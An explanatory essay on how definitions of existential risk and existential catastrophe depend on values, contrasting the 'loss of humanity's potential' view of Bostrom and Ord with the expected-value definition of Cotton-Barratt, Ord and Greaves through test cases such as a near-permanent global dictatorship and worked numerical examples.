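# How the definition of existential risk depends on values, and the proposal to define it by expected value

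## What existential catastrophe means and why values enter the definition

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ruins humanity's long-term future, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors permanently unable to recover. An existential risk is the chance of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in its current sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), and a small research field has since developed around it. Researchers in the field mostly agree that human extinction would be an existential catastrophe. They disagree about what else counts, and much of that disagreement is about values, since calling a future ruined requires some idea of what a better one would be like.

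### The two standard definitions

Most authors work from one of two definitions. Bostrom gave the better known one in 2013, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) quote it in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". In *The Precipice*, a book for general readers, Toby Ord (2020) shortened this considerably, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

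In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey of the possible definitions, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are nearly equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because a humanity that no longer exists has no potential left. By "humanity" Ord means something close to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", so our potential could pass to successors of a different kind. Ord's definition also omits the word "permanent", but Greaves notes that Ord's discussion makes the condition clear.

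Some terrible events are not existential catastrophes because their harm isn't permanent. In 2002 Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, because he thought humanity could eventually recover from them. In his later talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord likewise denies that Covid was an existential risk, though he puts its death toll above 25 million. An event that kills nobody can also count if its harm is permanent. Besides extinction, Ord includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as a world "with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

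Cotton-Barratt and Ord use a short story to explain why they reject a simpler definition of existential catastrophe that covers only extinction. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to rule out any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano blocks agriculture for decades and the last people die. The worst of the damage came when the regime took hold, thousands of years before the eruption, and from then on it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity. A definition that covers only extinction would count the eruption as the catastrophe instead.

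Greaves adds that the concern should be early extinction rather than extinction in general, since humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down. The end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if other beings who think and feel at least as richly take its place. She also lists outcomes that seem about as bad as early extinction even though people survive, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small population at subsistence level for good, or a change in climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. But anyone who adds outcomes to the list because they are "about as bad" as extinction needs a way to judge how bad outcomes are.

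### Where values come in

Bostrom's definition explicitly depends on values because it uses the word "desirable." Two readers can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a world of contented farmers is a desirable development or a stunted one. "Potential" also depends on values, though less obviously, because it means the potential for something good rather than everything that could happen. Humanity could perhaps fill the galaxy with prisons, but nobody would mourn the loss of that possibility.

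Neither Bostrom nor Ord says exactly what "potential" means. Michael Aird points out Bostrom's omission in an overview of the definitions for Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Ord makes "a deliberate choice not to define" how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Ord also leaves open how much potential must be lost, requiring only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to speak of "value", by which they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and they think Bostrom's "desirable future development" worked in the same way. The standard definitions are therefore more like templates, and readers have to fill in the missing part themselves.

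The missing part is an axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Suppose one world holds ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 6 on some scale, and another holds five billion, each with a wellbeing of 8. The smaller world is better under an axiology that ranks worlds by average wellbeing, but the larger is better under one that ranks them by total wellbeing, by 60 billion to 40 billion.

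Total utilitarianism, or totalism, is the view that an outcome is better the larger the sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives. This view makes the stakes enormous, because there could be so many future people. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite a low-range estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future beings even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If an event harmed nobody now alive but prevented all those people from being born, and their lives would have been good, a totalist must say that it destroyed almost all of the future's value. Someone who thinks morality is about making existing people happy, rather than creating more happy people, may see much less wrong with it.

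Nobody knows how the future will go, so a definition also has to account for chance. The usual way is to use expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a civilisation has an even chance of a future worth 100 units or one worth nothing, its expected value is 50. An event that cuts the chance of the good future to one in ten lowers the expected value to 10, a loss of four-fifths, even if nothing bad has happened yet.

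Whether such an event was a catastrophe may then depend on when one asks. It can be judged ex ante, by the prospects at the time, or ex post, by what in fact happens. Greaves gives an example in which the two judgements differ completely. Someone helps a stranger across the road, the small delay changes which people are later born, and a century later one of the resulting chains of events ends in a permanent tyranny. Ex post, the act brought about the loss of most of humanity's future. Ex ante, there was nothing wrong with it, and Greaves finds it at least "arguably a little strange" to call it a catastrophe.

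Definitions of existential catastrophe also differ in whether they are descriptive or evaluative. "The lake has lost nine-tenths of its fish" is a descriptive statement, which a biologist can check by counting. "The lake is ruined" is evaluative, and an angler and a swimmer may disagree about it even when they agree on the count. Similarly, a descriptive definition states only facts, such as the early death of every human being, while an evaluative one uses words such as "good", "desirable" or "value". Of the definitions that Greaves found in the literature, only those in terms of extinction are purely descriptive, and she rejects them as too narrow. They miss cases that worry almost everyone who studies the subject, but the definitions that include those cases depend on a view of the good.

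### Four test outcomes

The easiest way to see how much the choice of definition matters is to compare particular futures. The four named below cover most of the disagreement.

In Extinction, everyone dies soon, and no successors take humanity's place. Every standard definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, but how bad it is depends on values as well as facts. Greaves points out that totalism naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad, while some rival axiologies imply this less clearly, including those that give preventing suffering a very strong priority over creating happiness.

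Bostrom's list of ways humanity can fail includes never reaching "technological maturity", by which he means roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp object with the case of Plateau, in which people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without any major new technology. By Bostrom's standard, a civilisation that stops far short of technological maturity has failed, however happy its members are. Ord accepts this kind of verdict. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he reasons that if humanity could rise far above its present condition, freezing civilisation where it stands would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer at once but whose whole life may be much worse as a result.

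Cremer and Kemp reply that most people would find it odd to treat Plateau and a nuclear war that kills everyone as morally equivalent. They are probably right about most people, but the definition does not require the equivalence. Two events can both be existential catastrophes and still differ greatly in badness, as two crimes can both be felonies. It is still odd to call a billion years of decent life a catastrophe at all, and a reader who agrees has a reason to look for a different definition.

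In the Dictatorship example, a global tyranny takes over and has only a 1% chance of ever ending. The figure is Greaves's; Cotton-Barratt and Ord had earlier described a regime with "only a slight chance" of escape. They use it to show that Bostrom's word "permanent" causes a problem whether or not the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. If it doesn't count because escape remains possible, the term excludes exactly the sort of thing that people worried about existential risk want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was not permanent. Judged ex post, the takeover has about a 99% probability of being an existential catastrophe, and nobody can know for certain whether it is one while the regime lasts. Judged by expected value, it is one already. If life under the tyranny is worth nothing, the future's expected value is about one-hundredth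 of what it would be in freedom.

Flawed abundance is a rich and peaceful future with 10% of the value of the best feasible future, the one humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. Its inhabitants need not notice anything wrong. The flaw might be one Ord mentions, that their world will "forever fail to recognise some key form of harm or injustice". Losing 90% of the value of the best feasible future sounds like the destruction of most of our potential. But if humanity's prospects beforehand were so mixed that their expected value was also 10% of the best, then no expected value is lost when Flawed abundance arrives. So whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what one compares it with, as well as on one's axiology.

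### Why the classification matters

The definition matters because people use the term to set priorities. Greaves observes that the possible losses are so large that even a tiny cut in the probability of an existential catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value, in which case preventing one should plausibly be among our top priorities. A threat that meets the definition therefore has a strong claim on money and attention. Cremer and Kemp report that institutions working on existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, that the idea has entered reports by the UN Secretary-General setting out a vision for the organisation, and that think-tanks have carried the advice of prominent researchers into the British government. If Plateau is an existential catastrophe, some of that effort should go into making sure that technological progress never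 stops, but otherwise such work might look pointless or even dangerous.

Published estimates of risk also depend on the definition. Suppose two forecasters agree about every fact, put the chance of Extinction at 5% and the chance of Plateau at 10%, and ignore all other outcomes. One counts Plateau as an existential catastrophe and publishes 15%, while the other does not and publishes 5%. A reader who compares the two numbers will think the forecasters disagree about what is going to happen, when they disagree only about which outcomes are bad enough to count as existential catastrophes.

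A similar confusion affects the most famous estimate in the field. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He meant it as a rough personal judgement, and in a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reproduces, he asks readers to take from such numbers only "the right order of magnitude". The figure covers unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower, but people often repeat it as an estimate of extinction. Steven Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, correctly gives the figure in the text as the chance of "existential catastrophe", but the headline refers to human extinction. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, introduce an interview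 with Ord with a one-in-six chance of "being extinguished this century", which a hurried reader will easily take to mean that everybody dies.

Specialists blur the terms too. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, gives Bostrom's wide definition and then treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable for its purposes. That is harmless unless someone carries a number from one text into another. A sentence by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, which Convergence Analysis discusses, is harder to excuse. They assumed that a pandemic arising from a certain kind of research had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Beard and colleagues, reviewing the estimate, had to work out whether this meant that one in ten thousand such pandemics would wipe out humanity, or that one in ten thousand would carry some risk of doing so. They chose the first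 reading, because surely any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means.

Some experts draw the line at extinction in practice. According to IFLScience's *Global Experts Identify 17 “Catastrophic” Threats To Human Health This Century* (2026), a commission named 17 catastrophic threats in October 2026, in an outlook to 2100, and also labelled two of them as having "extinction potential". Most people can understand that label without settling what makes a future good. But it does not fit Dictatorship, in which people go on living, however miserably, and most writers on existential risk do not think the gain in clarity justifies leaving that case out.

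Those writers and their critics hold four main views of what should count as an existential catastrophe. Many follow Bostrom and Ord in defining it as the loss of humanity's potential, though they differ over whether "potential" means the best future still possible or something closer to a likely one. Others define it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and treat the size of that fraction as a matter of choice. Critics who object to building a theory of the good into the term would rather define it by facts that people with very different values can recognise, such as extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Some would drop the threshold and place long-run harms on a continuum. This view also casts doubt on Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

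## The view that existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's potential

Defining existential catastrophe as lost potential is attractive mainly because it explains with one idea why extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia belong in the same category. In a talk in London in 2019, Ord called the last two a "world in ruins" and a "world in chains". Extinction kills everyone, while a world in chains might begin with few deaths, but all three permanently reduce humanity's wide range of possible futures to a few poor ones.

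Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the paper behind the 2013 definition, sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity and what happens then. Humanity may die out before reaching it. It may survive but never reach it, because civilisation collapses permanently, stagnates, or repeatedly collapses and recovers. It may reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", for example if machines without consciousness replace us and nobody is left to enjoy the wealth they produce. Or it may reach maturity without such flaws and ruin its prospects afterwards. By "dismally" Bostrom means that only a small part of the achievable value remains within reach, and by "irremediably" that nobody can feasibly fix this later.

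This view also sensibly dates the catastrophe to when the potential is lost, even if the worst effects come later. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord on climate change, whose worst effects might arrive long after the actions that caused them. If people alive today made such a disaster all but certain, Ord would say that the existential catastrophe happened today. His estimates for the next hundred years therefore include slow disasters whose point of no return falls within the century. Bostrom calls the outcome an existential success if our descendants realise a reasonably large part of their potential before the universe runs down.

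Irreversibility matters for policy too. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity has mostly learned by trial and error, which works only if there is a next time. A government can study its failed response to a flood and prepare better for the next one, but humanity would have no such second chance after an existential catastrophe.

### Safety first, values later

Defenders also claim that people can accept the definition before they agree on what a good future would be. Bostrom argues that our present ideas about value may be confused and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes, so it makes sense to keep our options open and get better at choosing between them. We would need better judgement, more technology, a greater ability to coordinate globally, and values that had not become corrupted along the way. In a note, he suggests that humanity should ideally even acquire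 the means to end its own existence, so that it could do so in the unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured it.

Ord turns the idea into a plan with three stages. Humanity should begin by reaching "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, an essay that collects Ord's passages on the subject, includes his arithmetic. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. But suppose that it started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would then be

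(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%, however many centuries passed. Security in this sense does not require zero risk. It requires that the total risk over the whole future stay small, and the essay points out that a constant risk could also achieve this if it were tiny enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year, for a trillion years, adds up to only about 1%.

The next stage is the "Long Reflection", in which humanity, now safe, works out what it wants to do with its future. Ord thinks it could last for centuries, and he imagines a public conversation that anyone could join. People would have to decide, for example, how to govern many planets and whether to let human beings change in different directions over millions of years. Ord doesn't answer these questions. He describes humanity today as "pluripotent", biologists' term for cells that can still develop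 into many kinds of tissue. The last stage is to achieve our potential, which he says can wait.

The order of the stages is supposed to keep the definition neutral. Suppose one person hopes for a small, contemplative civilisation on Earth, and another for a billion settled worlds. They disagree about what humanity should do with its potential, but extinction or a global tyranny would prevent both futures. They can therefore work together on existential security and argue about the rest later. Ord also offers several moral reasons for doing this work. Someone unmoved by the number of future people might still feel that we owe it to past generations not to throw away what they built.

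Everyone could agree on a future and it could still be a bad one. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone made the same wish, he says, we would still face the existential risk of choosing unwisely, so we have good reason to reflect first.

The plan is less neutral towards people who do not want to wait. If the first person wants an immediate, permanent ban on settling space, the ban would rule out most of what the second person values. Under Ord's plan, both would leave the question open. That is a reasonable compromise between people who doubt their own views, but it is demanding for someone who is confident that space settlement would be a disaster. Another objection is that the plan is circular.

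### Potential as the best future still possible

Even if the Long Reflection settled the value of every possible future, the definition would still be incomplete. Humanity has many possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible, and we need a rule that turns this range into a single measure of potential. Greaves considers three rules, two of which she traces to an endnote in *The Precipice*. Dictatorship, the global tyranny with a 1% chance of ever ending, is a good test of them. It should count as an existential catastrophe, since Ord includes cases in which there remains "some remote chance of recovery".

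The simplest rule equates potential with the value of the best future that remains possible. Potential can then fall as options disappear, but it can never rise, because a future that is impossible now cannot become possible later. Greaves compares this to someone who stays home from a party and so never meets the person they would have spent their life with. Every loss of potential is therefore permanent under this rule, as Bostrom and Ord want.

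The rule gives the wrong answer for Dictatorship. As long as the regime might fall, the best future open to humanity is almost as good as it was before, even though almost all the likely futures are now terrible.

Greaves also doubts that the best possible future ever gets worse. Random quantum fluctuations could in principle reassemble an extinct humanity, atom for atom, though the probability is extremely small. Even extinction therefore does not make the best future strictly impossible, so a definition that relies on strict possibility would not count anything as an existential catastrophe.

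The expansion of the universe may be an exception. Ord notes that galaxies pass beyond our reach every year, which reduces our potential by about one part in five billion annually. If those losses are final, the rule looks even worse, because a century's delay in leaving the Earth would reduce our potential by one part in fifty million, while a nearly permanent world tyranny would barely reduce it at all.

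A defender may reply that fluctuations don't matter because only "live" possibilities should count. But Greaves replies that a possibility is live because it is probable enough, so this answer brings probabilities into the definition, which then needs a probability threshold. Suppose we define potential as the highest value that humanity has at least a 5% chance of reaching, and assume that anyone who escapes a tyranny reaches a good future. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of ending now counts as a catastrophe. But a tyranny with a 4% chance of ending would also destroy our potential, while one with a 6% chance would leave it untouched, and it is hard to believe that so small a difference matters so much.

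Greaves concludes that an event can be an existential catastrophe simply because it makes much worse futures far more likely and much better ones far less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had similarly written that potential "isn't binary". A tyranny can reduce potential without eliminating it, and we need some view of how likely different futures are to say by how much.

### Potential as what humanity could expect if it acted well

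Another rule measures humanity's potential by the expected value of the future if humanity follows its best possible course of action. This matches one ordinary use of the word "potential". A teacher who says that a lazy pupil has great potential means that the pupil could do well with some effort, though the teacher may not expect much effort. Potential under this rule still depends on events that humanity can't control. If an unstoppable asteroid were on its way, even the best course of action would achieve little, and our potential would be almost gone.

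Moral philosophers debate a similar question about individuals. According to *Probabilism*, a paper on that debate, "possibilists" think a person ought to do their part in the best plan open to them over time, while "actualists" think what the person would go on to do also matters. Measuring potential by humanity's best course is closer to the possibilist approach, because it ignores how people are likely to behave.

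In Dictatorship, though, the problem is how people are likely to behave. The regime survives because its rulers cling to power and its officials obey them. If humanity followed its best course, the rulers would step down tomorrow and the future would be promising again. Greaves rejects the rule because it assumes away the behavior that makes the case so bad.

Perhaps the rule could be repaired by considering only what the regime's victims could achieve if they acted as well as possible. Against a government with advanced weapons and total surveillance, that might be very little, and then Dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe. But the repair doesn't work for every dystopia, such as Ord's example of a world that permanently commits itself to a single fundamentalist religion. If everybody believes in it, there are no victims trying to escape, and humanity could still achieve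 its potential by giving up the religion. The rule therefore wouldn't count this world as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity never fulfills its potential.

### Potential as expected value

The remaining rule equates humanity's potential with the expected value of its future, given everything that might happen, including tyranny and folly. It doesn't assume that people will act well. Under this rule, dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe because it removes nearly all the expected value. Greaves concludes that, if we understand potential correctly, defining existential catastrophe by lost potential is theoretically equivalent to defining it by lost expected value. She prefers the second wording because it is less confusing.

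She says that her argument for this, which works by elimination, is not conclusive. It shows that a usable notion of potential must take account of probabilities, but not that only a plain average will work, although the 5% cut-off suggests that the alternatives have their own problems. A defender can also point to two kinds of case in which lost potential and lost expected value seem to differ.

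One of them concerns permanence. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They outnumber all the people we would expect to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 everything is back to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as the loss from early extinction. But humanity's potential, in the everyday sense, has survived, because people in 2200 can still achieve everything they could have achieved otherwise.

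Greaves handles this by adding "permanent" to her preferred definition. One way to make that precise is to ask whether, for every later date, the event greatly lowers the expected value of the future from that date onwards. The sadist's crime does not, because the future from 2200 onwards is as good as before. A dictatorship does, if we judge by the prospects when the regime takes over, because we must then expect less from every later century, even if humanity is lucky and escapes. With this addition the two definitions agree again, though a defender of potential can fairly say that the word "potential" suggested permanence from the start.

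The other kind of case involves choice. Suppose that humanity becomes complacent. Nothing stops people from changing course, but they lose interest in anything beyond their own comfort, and a great future becomes a tenth as likely as it was. If the other futures are worth little by comparison, about nine-tenths of the expected value is gone. Yet it would be more natural to say that humanity is neglecting its potential than that it has lost it. In his overview for Convergence Analysis, Aird likewise distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well.

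Greaves could answer that if no later generation will change its mind, the future will be just as bad as if none could. This is true, and someone who is only measuring what is at stake can ignore the difference. But it matters to someone deciding what to do, because complacent people may still be persuaded to change course, whereas a new regime or a ruined environment may leave nobody able to do so.

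Ord's own plan depends on this distinction. Its last stage is to achieve our potential, which makes sense only if we can fall short of it by choosing badly. If potential is an expected value, which is an average, then an unusually lucky humanity would exceed its potential, which sounds strange. Ord therefore seems to use the word both for a level that humanity might reach and for its prospects of coming close to that level. Greaves's rule captures the prospects, and it handles Dictatorship better than the other two. But it changes the meaning of "potential" when Ord talks about achieving it, so her equivalence is better taken as a proposal for how to use the word than as an account of what he has always meant.

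## The view that existential catastrophe is a large loss of expected value

In their 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". This definition does not use the word "potential", though five years later Ord defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrive at their wording by testing two older definitions on two imaginary tyrannies.

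The extinction-only definition fails for the regime that ends with the supervolcano. Bostrom's definition handles that case, but the word "permanent" becomes a problem if humanity has even a slight chance of escaping the regime.

Under the definition by expected value, the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens. It makes a good future far less likely, which removes most of the expected value. If humanity later escapes, the takeover was still an existential catastrophe, and the escape was a large gain that made up for it. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, because it lost most of the expected value when the regime took over and most of the remainder when escape became impossible.

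Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that their definition depends heavily on the words "expected value". Because "value" covers whatever we care about, the definition doesn't require anyone to be a utilitarian. Someone who cares about knowledge or justice as well as happiness can include them, and Greaves likewise allows that a large enough loss of something other than wellbeing could count. "Expected" requires probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call for objective ones, which raises its own problems. But they point out that Bostrom's "potential" needs similar assumptions about probability, though these are left implicit.

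### Dictatorship in numbers

The report contains no figures, but a few invented ones make the definition easier to judge. Let extinction be worth 0 and a flourishing future 100. At first, humanity has an 80% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of extinction, so the expected value of its future is 80. Then the tyranny of Dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance of ever ending. If life under the regime is worth 0 and its end would lead to a flourishing future, the expected value is now 1. The takeover reduces the expected value by 79 points, or 98.75%.

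Suppose the regime later installs a surveillance system that makes escape impossible. Expected value falls from 1 to 0, a loss of 100% of what remained. The takeover and the surveillance system both count as existential catastrophes. The surveillance system is slightly worse by percentage, even though it reduced expected value by only 1 point, compared with 79 for the takeover.

The result also depends heavily on how bad the regime is. If life under it is worth 2 rather than 0, the takeover is nearly as disastrous as before, but closing the escape route removes only about a third of the remaining value. If an event must remove more than half of the expected value to count as a catastrophe, closing the escape route no longer qualifies.

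| Value of life under the regime | Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Regime takes over | 80 | 1 | 79 | 98.75% |
| 0 | Escape route closes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | Regime takes over | 80 | 2.98 | 77.02 | about 96% |
| 2 | Escape route closes | 2.98 | 2 | 0.98 | about 33% |

Few people could say with confidence whether life under a given tyranny is worth 0 or 2 on a scale of 100. Yet this tiny difference determines whether humanity suffers one existential catastrophe or two. With a 50% threshold, the count changes when life under the regime is worth about 1.

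This makes the label a poor guide to how much effort an event deserves. Before the takeover, cutting its probability by one percentage point would save 0.79 points of expected value. Under the regime, cutting by one percentage point the probability that the escape route closes would save 0.01 points. A defender of the definition can reply that people living under the regime no longer have 80 points to protect, and that a measure based on fractions reflects that the slim chance of escape is nearly all they have left. Anyone choosing between the two projects needs to know the size of each loss in points as well as the fraction lost.

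### What the fraction is a fraction of

The phrase "a large fraction of expected value" also doesn't specify which value to count. Suppose that aliens we will never meet have a future worth 10,000 points. If we include their future in the total, Dictatorship removes 79 points out of 10,080, which is less than 1%. Greaves therefore adds the words "of the future of humanity". She wants to count our effects on animals and other beings, but not whatever would happen the same way without us.

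Percentage losses of value also depend on where the scale puts zero, unless zero has a fixed meaning. The same is true of temperature. A fall from 20°C to 10°C is a loss of half in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit it is a fall from 68 to 50, or about a quarter.

Greaves solves both problems with an extinction benchmark. She defines the value of humanity's future as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. An event is then an existential catastrophe if the expected value it removes is more than a certain fraction of what immediate, painless extinction would remove. In symbols,

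E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X]).

Here V is value and E[V] is its expected value as things stand. C is the event, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is the loss threshold, a fraction below 1. In Dictatorship, with the regime worth 0, the left side is 80 − 1 = 79. With α at 90%, the right side is 0.9 × (80 − 0) = 72, so the takeover qualifies.

The aliens' 10,000 points appear in every term, so they cancel out and no longer affect the result. The scale's zero point cancels in the same way. Similarly, a fall from 20°C to 10°C is half as large as a fall from 20°C to freezing, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The example sets the value of extinction at 0 only to make the sums easier.

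The oddity about the escape route remains under this benchmark. The benchmark measures what humanity's future is worth at the time, which is only 1 point once the regime has taken over, so closing the route still destroys 100% of that value. By the same reasoning, an accident that killed the last people a week before the universe became uninhabitable would be an existential catastrophe, because it would destroy all the value that remained. Always measuring losses against the original 80 points would avoid this, but then nothing that happened under the regime would count as an existential catastrophe, even if it killed everyone. A benchmark that shrinks with our prospects is probably better, as long as nobody takes "existential catastrophe" to mean a large loss in absolute terms.

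The inequality also fails as a definition if humanity's prospects are already worse than extinction, because the right side is then negative and even an event that changes nothing satisfies it. Greaves assumes for simplicity that early extinction would be enormously bad, and says that people who reject this, for instance because of their views on population ethics, would need a different benchmark.

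Even with the benchmark in place, applying the definition requires a view of how well things were going before. Carlsmith (2022) makes this point in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on the danger that AI systems might permanently disempower humanity. Suppose a pessimist thinks that humanity had only a 2% chance of flourishing and would otherwise have died out, so that the expected value was 2. If life under the regime is worth 2, the takeover raises the expected value to 2.98, because the regime at least keeps people alive. An optimist who started from 80 could agree with her about everything the regime will do and still disagree about whether its arrival was a catastrophe.

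That result is inconvenient but not absurd, because how much we lose from an event depends on what we would have had otherwise. An operation that leaves a patient unable to walk is a disaster for someone who was healthy but may be a relief for someone who was dying. The inconvenience is that the expected value of humanity's whole future is much harder to estimate than a patient's chances. A forecaster who publishes a figure for existential risk on this definition should also publish their estimate of that value.

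### Choosing the threshold

Greaves suggests 90% for the loss threshold but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Ord's requirement that "very little remains" is closer to 90%. Convergence Analysis would amend Ord's definition to say "the vast majority" of our potential. It would class smaller permanent losses as trajectory changes, a broader term for lasting changes in how well the long-run future goes.

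The choice of threshold matters most for losses that are serious but not close to total. If a change in climate permanently cut the number of people who can live at any one time by 70%, without affecting how well they live or how long humanity lasts, a totalist would say that it removed about 70% of the future's value. It would then be an existential catastrophe at a 50% threshold but not at a 90% threshold.

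The choice of threshold also matters for near misses. Suppose that two nuclear powers enter a stand-off that has a 60% chance of ending in a war that kills everyone. Humanity's expected value falls from 80 to 32, a loss of 60%. Diplomats then reach a settlement, and the expected value returns to 80. At a 50% threshold, the stand-off was an existential catastrophe, even though nobody died and nothing was permanently damaged. The same reasoning implies that a tyranny was a catastrophe even if it later fell, but that is much easier to accept because the tyranny did some harm. At a 90% threshold, the war would need to be more than 90% likely, so few crises would qualify.

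A lower threshold can only raise published estimates of risk, since every event that passes the 90% test also passes the 50% test. It also makes it less accurate to assume, as is common, that a catastrophe leaves a future worth 0. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) keeps Bostrom's definition but uses expected value to compare actions. It splits an action's benefit into the part that comes from making existential catastrophe less likely and the part that comes from making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Its formula in effect assumes that every catastrophe leaves a future worth 0. The error is small if a catastrophe always leaves less than a tenth of the value. But at a 50% threshold, a catastrophe might leave 35 points out of 80. Counting the loss as 80 points instead of 45 would make preventing the catastrophe look almost twice as valuable as it is.

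Any threshold also requires a decision about what counts as one event. If humanity suffers twelve setbacks, each of which removes 20% of the remaining expected value, about 93% is lost, yet no single setback comes close to either threshold. Convergence Analysis argues that the term should cover slow disasters, including those that nobody notices at the time. One way to include them is to treat the whole decline as a single event. Another is to compare the expected value at two dates and ask whether enough has disappeared in between, as in one of the alternative definitions that Greaves considers. If the dates were far enough apart, that definition would count the decline as a catastrophe however many steps it took.

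### Whether the loss must be permanent

Cotton-Barratt and Ord left Bostrom's word "permanent" out of their definition, and Greaves put it back because of the case of the sadist whose astronomical crime is over by 2200. If the victims' suffering subtracts 79 points from a future worth 80, the loss equals the loss in Dictatorship. Without a condition of permanence, both events would then count as existential catastrophes.

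Adding the word "permanent" is not enough, because the sadist's damage is also permanent in one sense. It will always be true that the future from this century onwards contained far less value than we could have expected. The condition must therefore apply to humanity's prospects from every later date.

Taken literally, though, "every later date" is too strict. If humanity has a million years left, all of which would otherwise be equally valuable, a tyranny that is certain to rule for the first 990,000 and then collapse would destroy 99% of the value. But people living after the collapse would have prospects as good as if the tyranny had never existed, so a definition that required losses from every later date would exclude it. It would be strange to exclude this regime and include one that has a 1% chance of falling tomorrow. A better condition would require a loss spread over most of the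 time humanity has left, which would still exclude the sadist.

Whether to include such a condition depends on what the definition is for. Greaves defends it on practical grounds. The dangers that people actually worry about would lower the value of the whole future, and none of them involves an enormous but brief burst of suffering, so the condition directs attention to the real cases. She grants that each such restriction makes a definition more informative but less simple and less widely applicable. However, if somebody were about to commit the sadist's crime, preventing it would be as urgent as preventing Dictatorship, so a definition meant to pick out everything that bad would have to include it.

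### What the definition gains

The definition includes Dictatorship and also shows that it is almost as bad as extinction, since in the example the takeover loses 79 points and extinction would lose 80. Unlike Bostrom's definition, it measures losses from the future we could reasonably have expected rather than from the best future we might have had. A civilisation with mediocre prospects therefore does not suffer a catastrophe merely by turning out mediocre.

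The definition can be adapted to different theories of how to make decisions. Greaves uses expected value because it is standard, but says that people who prefer another way of judging uncertain prospects can substitute their own measure. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might then count an event as catastrophic that would not qualify under expected value.

These refinements make no difference for most events, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that all the definitions they discuss usually agree. The refinements help with a case like Plateau, the billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology. Someone who values Plateau at 5 on the scale used here will see a loss of 75 points out of 80, which is a catastrophe at either threshold, but someone who values it at 90 will think humanity has done better than expected. They will disagree about whether to call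 Plateau a catastrophe, but they can see that they disagree about how good such a life would be, and argue about that.

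## Existential hope and large gains in expected value

If an existential catastrophe is a large loss of expected value, there should also be events that cause a large gain. Suppose that, against the odds, the tyranny in Dictatorship falls. On the figures used earlier, the expected value of humanity's future rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe" and the chance of one "existential hope". English has no everyday word for the chance of something good that corresponds to "risk".

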